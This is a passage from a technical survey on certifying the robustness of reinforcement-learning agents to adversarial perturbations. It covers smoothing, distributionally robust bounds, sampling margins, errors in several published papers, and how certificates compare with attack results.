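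The paper justifies using a penalty partly by claiming that its set of input distributions can be non-convex when distance is measured after adding noise. As shown earlier, this claim is mistaken. The set is convex, but the search over x′ is difficult because it can have many local maxima. A large penalty helps with that search, so the method still makes sense.

The paper's main upper bound has a more serious problem. Take a single input with σ = 1, let p be the standard normal distribution, and let the loss always equal 1. An input that is always 0 has exactly the distribution p once noise is added, so it lies in the set for any radius, and the worst-case loss is 1. With the squared distance as cost, ρ = 0.5 and λ = 4, the printed bound is

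4 × 0.5 + 1 − 4 × 1 = −1.

The proof assumes that the noise is independent of the original input under every transport plan. In this example, the plan that moves nothing pairs each original input with noise of the same value.

Measuring the distance before adding the noise repairs the bound. The general dual then applies directly to the smoothed loss. For the squared distance in d dimensions, the repaired bound is higher than the printed one by λdσ². This difference does not depend on the classifier, so it does not affect the training method, but certificates computed from the printed formula can be too optimistic.

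### Moment sets

A moment set contains every distribution for which chosen averages, such as those of x and x², have known values or lie in known ranges. It is convex because an average is linear in the distribution. It has no centre, so the user needs no reference distribution, but it can contain distributions of very different shapes.

Suppose x has mean 0 and variance 1, and values of 2 or more are unsafe. For a normal distribution, the probability of an unsafe value is 2.3%. Across all distributions in the moment set, the highest probability is 20%, reached when x is 2 a fifth of the time and −0.5 otherwise. It cannot be higher because the polynomial ((x + 0.5)/2.5)² is never negative and is at least 1 when x ≥ 2, so its average is at least the probability of an unsafe value. That average is (1 + 0.25)/6.25 = 0.2 for every distribution in the set.

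*Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty* (Loureiro and Cunis, 2026) extends this idea to systems that move, such as an object in orbit. The equations of motion are known and deterministic, but only some moments of the starting state are known. The aim is to bound the probability that the system enters an unsafe region within time T.

The final state is usually a nonlinear function of the starting state. We can still obtain a linear problem by optimising over three distributions: one for the starting state, one for the time and state at which a trajectory stops, and one for how long trajectories spend in each part of the state space. For any smooth function v of time and state, the average of v at the end equals its average at the start plus the average change along the way. These equations are linear in the three distributions even when the motion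 is nonlinear.

The dual looks for a function ω(x, t), similar to the barrier functions that engineers use to prove that a system stays safe. It has four requirements:

- ω is at least 1 in the unsafe region.
- ω is never negative.
- ω never increases along a trajectory.
- At time 0, ω is at most a polynomial whose average follows from the known moments.

The probability of entering the unsafe region is at most the average of ω when trajectories stop. This average is at most the average of ω at the start, which is at most the known average of the polynomial.

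Loureiro and Cunis say the linear program is exact if the sets of states and times are closed and bounded and no trajectory leaves the set of allowed states. However, their formal definition of the problem uses the same time for all starting states, while the program lets each trajectory stop at its own time. Suppose an object starts at −1 or 0 with equal probability and moves right at speed 1, and the unsafe region runs from 1 to 1.1. The probability that the object is in the region at any one time is at most one half, but it is certain to pass through eventually. The program gives 1, which is the right answer for safety, but the answer to the problem as they define it is one half.

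The linear program still has infinitely many unknowns, so Lasserre's hierarchy approximates it by semidefinite programs, which are convex problems whose unknowns include matrices with no negative eigenvalues. In the dual, one restricts ω to polynomials of limited degree and proves each inequality by writing an expression as a sum of squares, as in the example above. Each program gives a valid upper bound, and under mild conditions the bounds converge to the linear program's value as the degree grows.

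The matrices grow quickly with the number of variables. With the four coordinates of CartPole and time as variables, products of up to three variables give a matrix with 56 rows. For an image of 84 × 84 pixels, products of up to two variables give about 25 million rows. The method also requires the equations of motion to be polynomials or ratios of polynomials, and they generally are not when a neural network controls the agent. It treats only the starting state as uncertain, so it does not cover an attacker who acts throughout the episode.

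### A relaxation for concave rewards

Convex relaxation can also simplify the search inside the Wasserstein dual. *Sampled-Data Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control of Multiplicative Systems* (Hsieh, 2026) studies systems whose state, such as an investor's wealth, is multiplied by a random factor in each period. The controller chooses a portfolio and a rebalancing frequency to maximise the worst-case expected utility over a Wasserstein ball around past data.

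Utility is a concave function of the market's returns, so for each data point x̂ the adversary minimises the sum of a concave reward r(x) and a convex penalty λ‖x − x̂‖². This sum is generally neither convex nor concave. Hsieh replaces the penalty with a linear function that lies below it and chooses the best slope before minimising over x. This can only lower the result, so it gives a lower bound on the worst-case utility. The new function is concave in x, so its minimum is at a corner of the set of possible returns. A box in d dimensions has 2^d corners, which is about a thousand for ten assets and a billion for thirty.

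The bound can be too low even when the radius is zero and the ball contains only the past data. Suppose an investor with logarithmic utility puts everything into one asset whose past returns were all zero, but which could return anything from −10% to 10%. The true expected utility is 0, but the relaxation gives −0.005, the average of log 0.9 and log 1.1. Hsieh's bound on this gap depends on how sharply the reward curves and how widely the returns can vary, but not on the radius.

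Hsieh states that the relaxation is exact when the reward is an affine function of the disturbance (a linear function plus a constant). The set of possible disturbances must also be convex. For example, suppose the disturbance is always 0 in the data but could be 0 or 1, the reward is −x, and the ball allows an average squared movement of 0.01. The adversary can then move 1% of the probability to 1, so the worst expected reward is −0.01. The relaxation gives −0.1 because it also allows every disturbance to be 0.1, which is impossible here. If every value between 0 and 1 were possible, −0.1 would be the true worst case.

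The table compares the three kinds of set.

| | Divergence ball | Wasserstein ball | Moment set |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it admits | Distributions that make outcomes more or less likely, within a limit on the density ratio's average penalty | Distributions that move outcomes at a limited average cost, including to values never seen before | All distributions with the given averages, whatever their shape |
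| What the user must know | The smoothing noise, the attack budget and the rewards of unattacked episodes; for some divergences, also the lowest possible reward | A cost of movement, a radius and the loss at every point the search may visit | The moments or their ranges, the possible outcomes and, for a moving system, its equations of motion |
| What must be solved | A concave maximisation over two numbers | A minimisation over one number, with a separate search for each sample | A linear program over distributions, approximated by semidefinite programs of growing size |

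## Computing certificates, and what experiments found

The dual objective contains an average over unattacked episodes. This average has no formula for a neural network in a simulator, so Mu and colleagues estimate it by running the smoothed policy many times. Li and colleagues use nearly the same procedure. Since the sampled episodes may be unusually good, the certificate holds with a stated confidence, usually 95% or 99%.

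### The sampling algorithm

Write h(J) for f*((η − J)/ν), the quantity that the dual averages. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the noise σ, the budget ε and a divergence, and calculate the radius ρ.
2. Run the smoothed policy without an attacker for a small number of episodes and record each total reward. Mu and colleagues use 1,000.
3. Solve the dual with the sample average in place of the true one, and keep the resulting ν and η.
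4. Run a larger number M of fresh episodes and calculate h for each, without changing ν and η. Mu and colleagues use 10,000.
5. Average these values and add the margin R√(log(2/α)/(2M)), where R is the range of h and 1 − α is the confidence level.
6. Put this upper limit into the dual objective. The certificate is η − νρ − ν × (the upper limit).

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its true mean.

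In the running example, with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) radius of 0.125, suppose the agent happens to win 92% of the first 1,000 episodes instead of 90%. Step 3 then gives ν = 0.76 instead of the ideal 0.805. If the average in step 5 were exact, this sampling error would lower the certificate only from 0.722 to 0.721.

The margin lowers the certificate more. Here h is 3.06 for a loss and 0.82 for a win, so with 10,000 episodes at 99% confidence, the margin lowers the certificate by 0.028, to 0.693. With a million episodes, the reduction would be 0.003.

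The threshold method of Kumar and colleagues also needs a margin. With the same number of episodes and the same confidence, its certificate falls from 0.783 to 0.756 if the margin is equally wide at every threshold. An exact binomial interval is narrower for probabilities near 0 or 1 and gives a certificate of about 0.77. Kumar and colleagues used such intervals for CartPole, where the reward is the number of steps the pole stays up, out of 200. They estimated the probability of surviving to each step with 99.975% confidence, so that all 200 estimates hold at once with 95% confidence. This gave slightly better certificates than a uniform margin.

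### Why the second sample must be fresh

By weak duality, the bound is valid for every ν and η, even if the first sample leads to a poor choice. But Hoeffding's inequality applies only if h is fixed before looking at the episodes used to estimate its average. An optimiser that reuses those episodes to choose ν and η tends to pick values for which they happen to give a favourable estimate.

In the extreme case, the sample contains no losses. An agent that wins 90% of its games wins ten in a row 35% of the time, and the optimiser then pushes ν towards zero and the estimated bound towards 1. With the same ν and η, a single loss in a fresh sample would turn the estimate into a huge negative number.

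The same caution applies to anything else the defender tunes. Mu and colleagues tune the hockey-stick parameter θ to get the best certificate, which is safe if they use only the first sample to do so. If a defender calculates 20 final certificates at 99% confidence and keeps the highest, the chance of an error can reach 20%. Dividing α by 20 restores the guarantee and widens the margin by only a quarter. A curve of certificates for 20 budgets needs the same correction if all its points must hold simultaneously. The threshold method doesn't need this correction, because its margin covers the whole reward distribution at once and that distribution doesn't depend on the attack budget.

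### The lowest possible reward

Hoeffding's inequality requires the range of values that h could take, which can be wider than the range in the sample. Since h is largest when the reward is lowest, the defender must know J_min, the lowest possible reward, or a lower bound on it. The total variation and hockey-stick duals also need J_min for their constraints.

Using the lowest observed reward instead can produce a false certificate. An agent that wins 99.99% of its games has a 37% chance of never losing in 10,000 episodes. If it never loses, the lowest observed reward is 1 and the observed range is zero, so the program certifies a winning probability of 1 for every budget. But in the worst game for this agent, an attack with ε = 4σ lowers the winning probability to 0.39. A procedure with a nominal confidence of 99% would therefore be wrong 37% of the time.

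Mu and colleagues write the constraint with a minimum over J(τ), without specifying whether τ ranges over all possible trajectories or only the sampled ones. Li and colleagues define the range in Hoeffding's inequality but don't give the values they used. A safe value is easy to find for many of the test problems. Rewards in one-round Pong, Freeway and CartPole are never negative, so zero is a safe lower bound. In the machine replacement problem of Li and colleagues, each step costs at most 5, so T steps cost at most 5T. Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must land on a pad, has no such obvious limit.

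A known but very low minimum keeps the certificate valid but can make it much weaker. In the earlier variant of the running example, a crash worth −10 occurs once in a million episodes, and the exact KL certificate is 0.693. With 10,000 episodes and Hoeffding's inequality, the best certificate is about −0.33, because the margin has to allow for a sample that happens to contain too few crashes. Exact binomial intervals at the two thresholds account for how rare crashes must be if none appeared. With these intervals, the threshold method certifies 0.74, so the choice of statistical method matters more here than the choice of divergence.

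### Errors in the printed programs

Both papers print step 3 with a sum over episodes where the derivation requires an average. For total variation, the printed program has no maximum when the sample contains three or more episodes, because the objective grows without limit as ν increases. For the hockey-stick divergence with θ of at least 1, the printed program's optimal value is just the lowest reward in the sample.

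Both papers report certificates that fall gradually as the budget grows, so their programs presumably take averages and the sum is a misprint. Either way, a poor choice of ν and η would weaken a certificate without invalidating it, because both papers use an average in the final step. Mu and colleagues have released their code, which partly reuses the training and attack code of Kumar and colleagues.

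Li and colleagues' pseudocode contains another apparent misprint. To compute exp(βJ), a program should add up an episode's rewards and then apply the exponential once, but the printed loop applies it at every step. With β = −0.2 and a reward of 1 per step, the result settles at about 0.71 after a few steps, so an agent that survives 10 steps would get about the same result as one that survives 200.

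### Certificates compared with undefended agents

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on one-round Pong, Freeway, CartPole and Mountain Car, using 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence. In Mountain Car, a car must reach a destination within 999 steps. Most of the agents were deep Q-networks, which take the action with the highest estimated future reward (Q-value). The Atari games, Pong and Freeway, occasionally repeated the agent's previous action at random. Without this, an agent could memorise a winning sequence of moves and ignore its observations, which would make it trivially robust.

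For comparison, they attacked agents trained and run without noise. Their attack searches for a small change to the observation that makes the agent choose an action with a low Q-value. It applies the change only when the harm exceeds a threshold, and it stops enlarging the change as soon as the agent switches action, which saves budget for later steps.

In Pong and CartPole, the smoothed agents' certified rewards were higher than the rewards that undefended agents earned under attack. An agent's certificate is a lower bound on its worst-case reward, while its reward under any attack is an upper bound. The smoothed agents therefore have the better worst case, apart from sampling error, even if the attack was weak.

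However, in full-length Pong, which ends when one side has scored 21 goals, the certificates were lower than the attacked agent's reward. Kumar and colleagues explain that their bound allows for a game in which one perturbation affects all later rewards. In Pong, little carries over between rounds except the paddles' positions and the ball's momentum, so an error in one round barely affects the next.

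Most of the computing time goes into running episodes. On one graphics processor, an episode took up to 0.2 seconds in CartPole, 0.46 in one-round Pong and 1.36 in Freeway, so ten thousand episodes take up to about half an hour, 77 minutes and nearly four hours respectively. Mu and colleagues report that their optimisation takes 0.016 seconds per budget in CartPole, compared with 0.039 for the threshold method, and that both take about 0.03 in Freeway. The difference in CartPole is too small to matter in practice.

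### Attacks on actions

Mu and colleagues used 99% confidence for both their own method and the threshold method. Besides the l₂ comparison discussed earlier, they certified agents against l₁ attacks. More noise made these agents more robust until it began to interfere with their play.

They also certified a CartPole agent against an attacker who can change a limited number of its actions. During both training and testing, the defender gives the agent a fixed probability at each step of taking an action other than its preferred one. Their test attack intervenes only when the best and worst actions differ greatly in value. A higher probability of random replacement made the agent more robust.

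For example, suppose an agent has two actions and takes the one it prefers 70% of the time and the other 30%. An attacker who reverses the preference at one step swaps these probabilities, which makes no trajectory more than 7/3 times as likely. If the agent loses 10% of games without an attack, it is therefore certified to lose at most 23.3% with one reversal.

| Reversed preferences | Best possible certificate | Certificate from the Rényi divergence of order 2 |
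|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.767 | 0.638 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.465 |
| 3 | 0.487 | 0.266 |

Mu and colleagues tune the order of the Rényi divergence, which can change the certificate a great deal. For a single reversal, the certificate approaches the best possible value of 0.767 as the order grows. However, under this defence the agent ignores its preferred action 30% of the time, so it will play many games badly.

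### Lipschitz bounds and searches over actions

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, gave the first certificates for an agent's total reward. Their attacker can change every observation by up to ε, so over H steps the total l₂ length can reach ε√H. Their simplest certificate uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the smoothed agent's expected reward can change:

certificate = E_p[J] − (J_max − J_min) × √(2/π) × ε√H/σ.

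With a total shift of σ/2, this bound gives 0.501 in the running example, compared with 0.783 from the threshold method. It is also worse than total variation, which gives 0.703, partly because the constant √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 is twice as large as necessary. The loss is also multiplied by the range of possible rewards, so a rare disaster that widens this range weakens the bound even if the agent almost never encounters it.

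Wu and colleagues themselves call this bound loose and prefer a bound based on a percentile of the rewards. The median reward under attack is at least the percentile p′ of the unattacked rewards, where p′ = Φ(−ε√H/σ). For a total shift of σ/2, p′ is the 31st percentile. This bound doesn't require a lowest reward, because it doesn't limit how bad the worst episodes can be. Mu and colleagues object that this work covers only attackers who don't react to events, but the adaptive lemma of Kumar and colleagues bounds the probability of any event, so it extends the percentile bound to reactive attackers.

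Wu and colleagues' third method changes how the agent acts. Instead of acting on one noisy observation, the agent averages the Q-values of each action over many noisy copies and takes the best. If v₁ and v₂ are the two highest averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, no change to the observation smaller than

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(v₁) − Φ⁻¹(v₂))

can alter the choice. With σ = 0.1 and averages of 0.7 and 0.5, the limit is 0.026. Wu and colleagues estimate the range for the rescaling from a sample of states. This is safe because they also clip the network's outputs to that range.

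For a larger attack, similar limits show which other actions become possible. A program can then search the tree of all episodes the attacker could cause and find the lowest reward. The search requires a deterministic environment, and the tree can grow exponentially. Twenty steps with two possible actions at each step allow about a million episodes, although pruning and stored results reduce the work.

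Wu and colleagues applied their methods to agents from nine training algorithms. RadialRL, which trains against a bound on the worst-case loss, gave the best certificates on Freeway. On Pong, a version of the 2020 state-adversarial defence did best, but the tree search certified a reward above zero only for small noise and small attacks.

### Training for higher certificates

For a fixed ε/σ, the certificates of Kumar, Mu, Li and their colleagues depend only on the distribution of rewards the agent earns with noise but no attack. Training can raise the certificates only by improving that distribution.

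*CAMP in the Odyssey* presents a training method for this purpose that trains two Q-networks on noisy observations. The reference network learns in the usual way. The primary network learns to imitate the reference network's choices while widening the gap between its own two highest Q-values, which makes noise less likely to change the action. Training a single network for both aims made it overestimate Q-values.

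The certificates are computed from 10,000 new episodes using the method of Kumar and colleagues, so the approximations in the theory behind this training cannot invalidate them. CAMP gave higher certificates than training with ordinary Gaussian noise in CartPole, three Atari games and a motorway driving simulation. The largest gain was in CartPole with five frames of observation and σ = 0.4, where the certified reward doubled for budgets between 0.2 and 1. Gains in the Atari games were smaller. CAMP training took about twice as long in most environments, for example 28 hours instead of 13 for one-round Pong.

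The paper also reports that CAMP widened the minimum gap between Q-values in 10,000 games of CartPole. But even the largest of these minimum gaps was only 0.0002, while Q-values can exceed 80. The method therefore does little to help in the states where the agent is least certain, and the higher certificates must come from better decisions in other states.

Li and colleagues raise certificates by training risk-averse agents. They train agents to maximise exponential utility with different values of β, then certify each agent for its expected reward and for exponential utility at other levels of risk aversion. In Lunar Lander, certificates for expected reward rose as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. Certificates in CartPole and machine replacement also rose with moderate risk aversion and fell when it was too strong.

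In machine replacement, an ordinary repair costs 2 and one at the final stage of wear costs 5. The best policy repairs the machine once its wear passes a threshold, and risk-averse training lowers that threshold. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent that repairs early is more likely to make the same decision when a reading is wrong. However, early repair affects the certificate only by changing the unattacked rewards. It avoids some of the expensive failures that a worst-case reweighting would make more common. If the agent repairs too early, it pays for ordinary repairs too often, and its rewards fall in nearly every episode.

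The KL dual predicts a similar pattern. As shown earlier, its certificate is the exponential utility of the unattacked agent minus a penalty, with ν = 1/|β|. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation s, the best |β| is ε/(σs). The ideal risk aversion is therefore moderate and grows with the attack budget. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that risk-averse training helps most at larger budgets, but they used total variation and hockey-stick divergences, so this KL formula is only a guide.

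Each of their curves comes from one trained policy, and results can vary between training runs. Kumar and colleagues trained their Freeway agents five times at each noise level because training was unstable. A drop between β = −0.7 and β = −0.8 in one environment could be chance, but this is less likely because the same pattern appears in three environments.

### Budgets much larger than the noise

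The Lunar Lander experiments used noise with σ = 0.05 and budgets up to 1, so the largest attack was 20 times the standard deviation of the noise. The last column of the table gives the highest certificate that can be proved from the reward distribution for an agent that wins 99% of its games when it is not attacked.

| Budget ε | ε/σ | Total variation radius | Highest provable probability of winning |
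|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.383 | 0.908 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.683 | 0.628 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.954 | 0.047 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.9999994 | practically 0 |

At ε = 0.2, the total variation certificate gives 95.4% of the weight to the lowest possible reward and only 4.6% to the average of the agent's worst episodes. Certificates for different policies should therefore be almost equal at this budget and above, provided they all use the same lowest reward. If Li and colleagues' curves remain clearly apart at budgets well above 0.2, the theory can't explain the gap.

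Using the lowest observed reward would produce such a separation, because each curve would level off near the worst episode in that policy's sample, and risk-averse training tends to make the worst episodes less bad. The misprinted hockey-stick radius could also make the l₂ certificates too high. At σ = 0.05, ε = 0.05 and θ = 2, the misprinted radius is almost zero instead of 0.19. Neither explanation is certain, but rankings of policies at these large budgets are weak evidence about their real robustness.

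The sample size also limits the guarantee. If an agent wins all 10,000 episodes, the lower bound on its winning probability is only 0.9995 at 99% confidence. An attack with ε = 4σ reduces that bound to 0.25. Certifying larger attack budgets requires more noise or far more episodes.

### Attacks on smoothed agents

The true worst case lies between the certificate and the lowest reward any attack has achieved. Kumar and colleagues' smoothed agents did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed, which could mean that the certificates were loose or that the attack was weak. The attack was the same one used on undefended agents, except that it averaged the Q-values over 128 noise samples.

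Kumar and colleagues suggest one reason the attack may have been weak. A smoothed classifier averages over noise before predicting, but a smoothed agent acts on a single noisy observation. Even if an attacker makes a bad action look best on average, the agent may still choose a good one. A stronger attack might directly maximise the probability of the bad action.

*CAMP in the Odyssey* reports the same kind of gap for two attacks, each tested over 1,000 episodes, and gives another reason for it. The attacks start using their budget at the first step instead of saving it for the steps where it would do the most damage. In Pong, the budget may be used up before the ball reaches the paddle.

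In games that depend heavily on luck, like the earlier raffle, even a perfect attack would leave a gap between the certificate and the attack result. Attack results alone can't show whether a gap comes from luck or from a weak attack. A better attack would lower the upper end of the interval, and a certificate that uses more information, such as separate estimates for each random seed, would raise the lower end.

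In some of Wu and colleagues' experiments, the lowest reward found by the tree search equalled the reward under a standard attack, so both gave the exact worst case. This held for several agents over a wide range of attack sizes. The search can find the exact value because it follows the environment's actual transitions.
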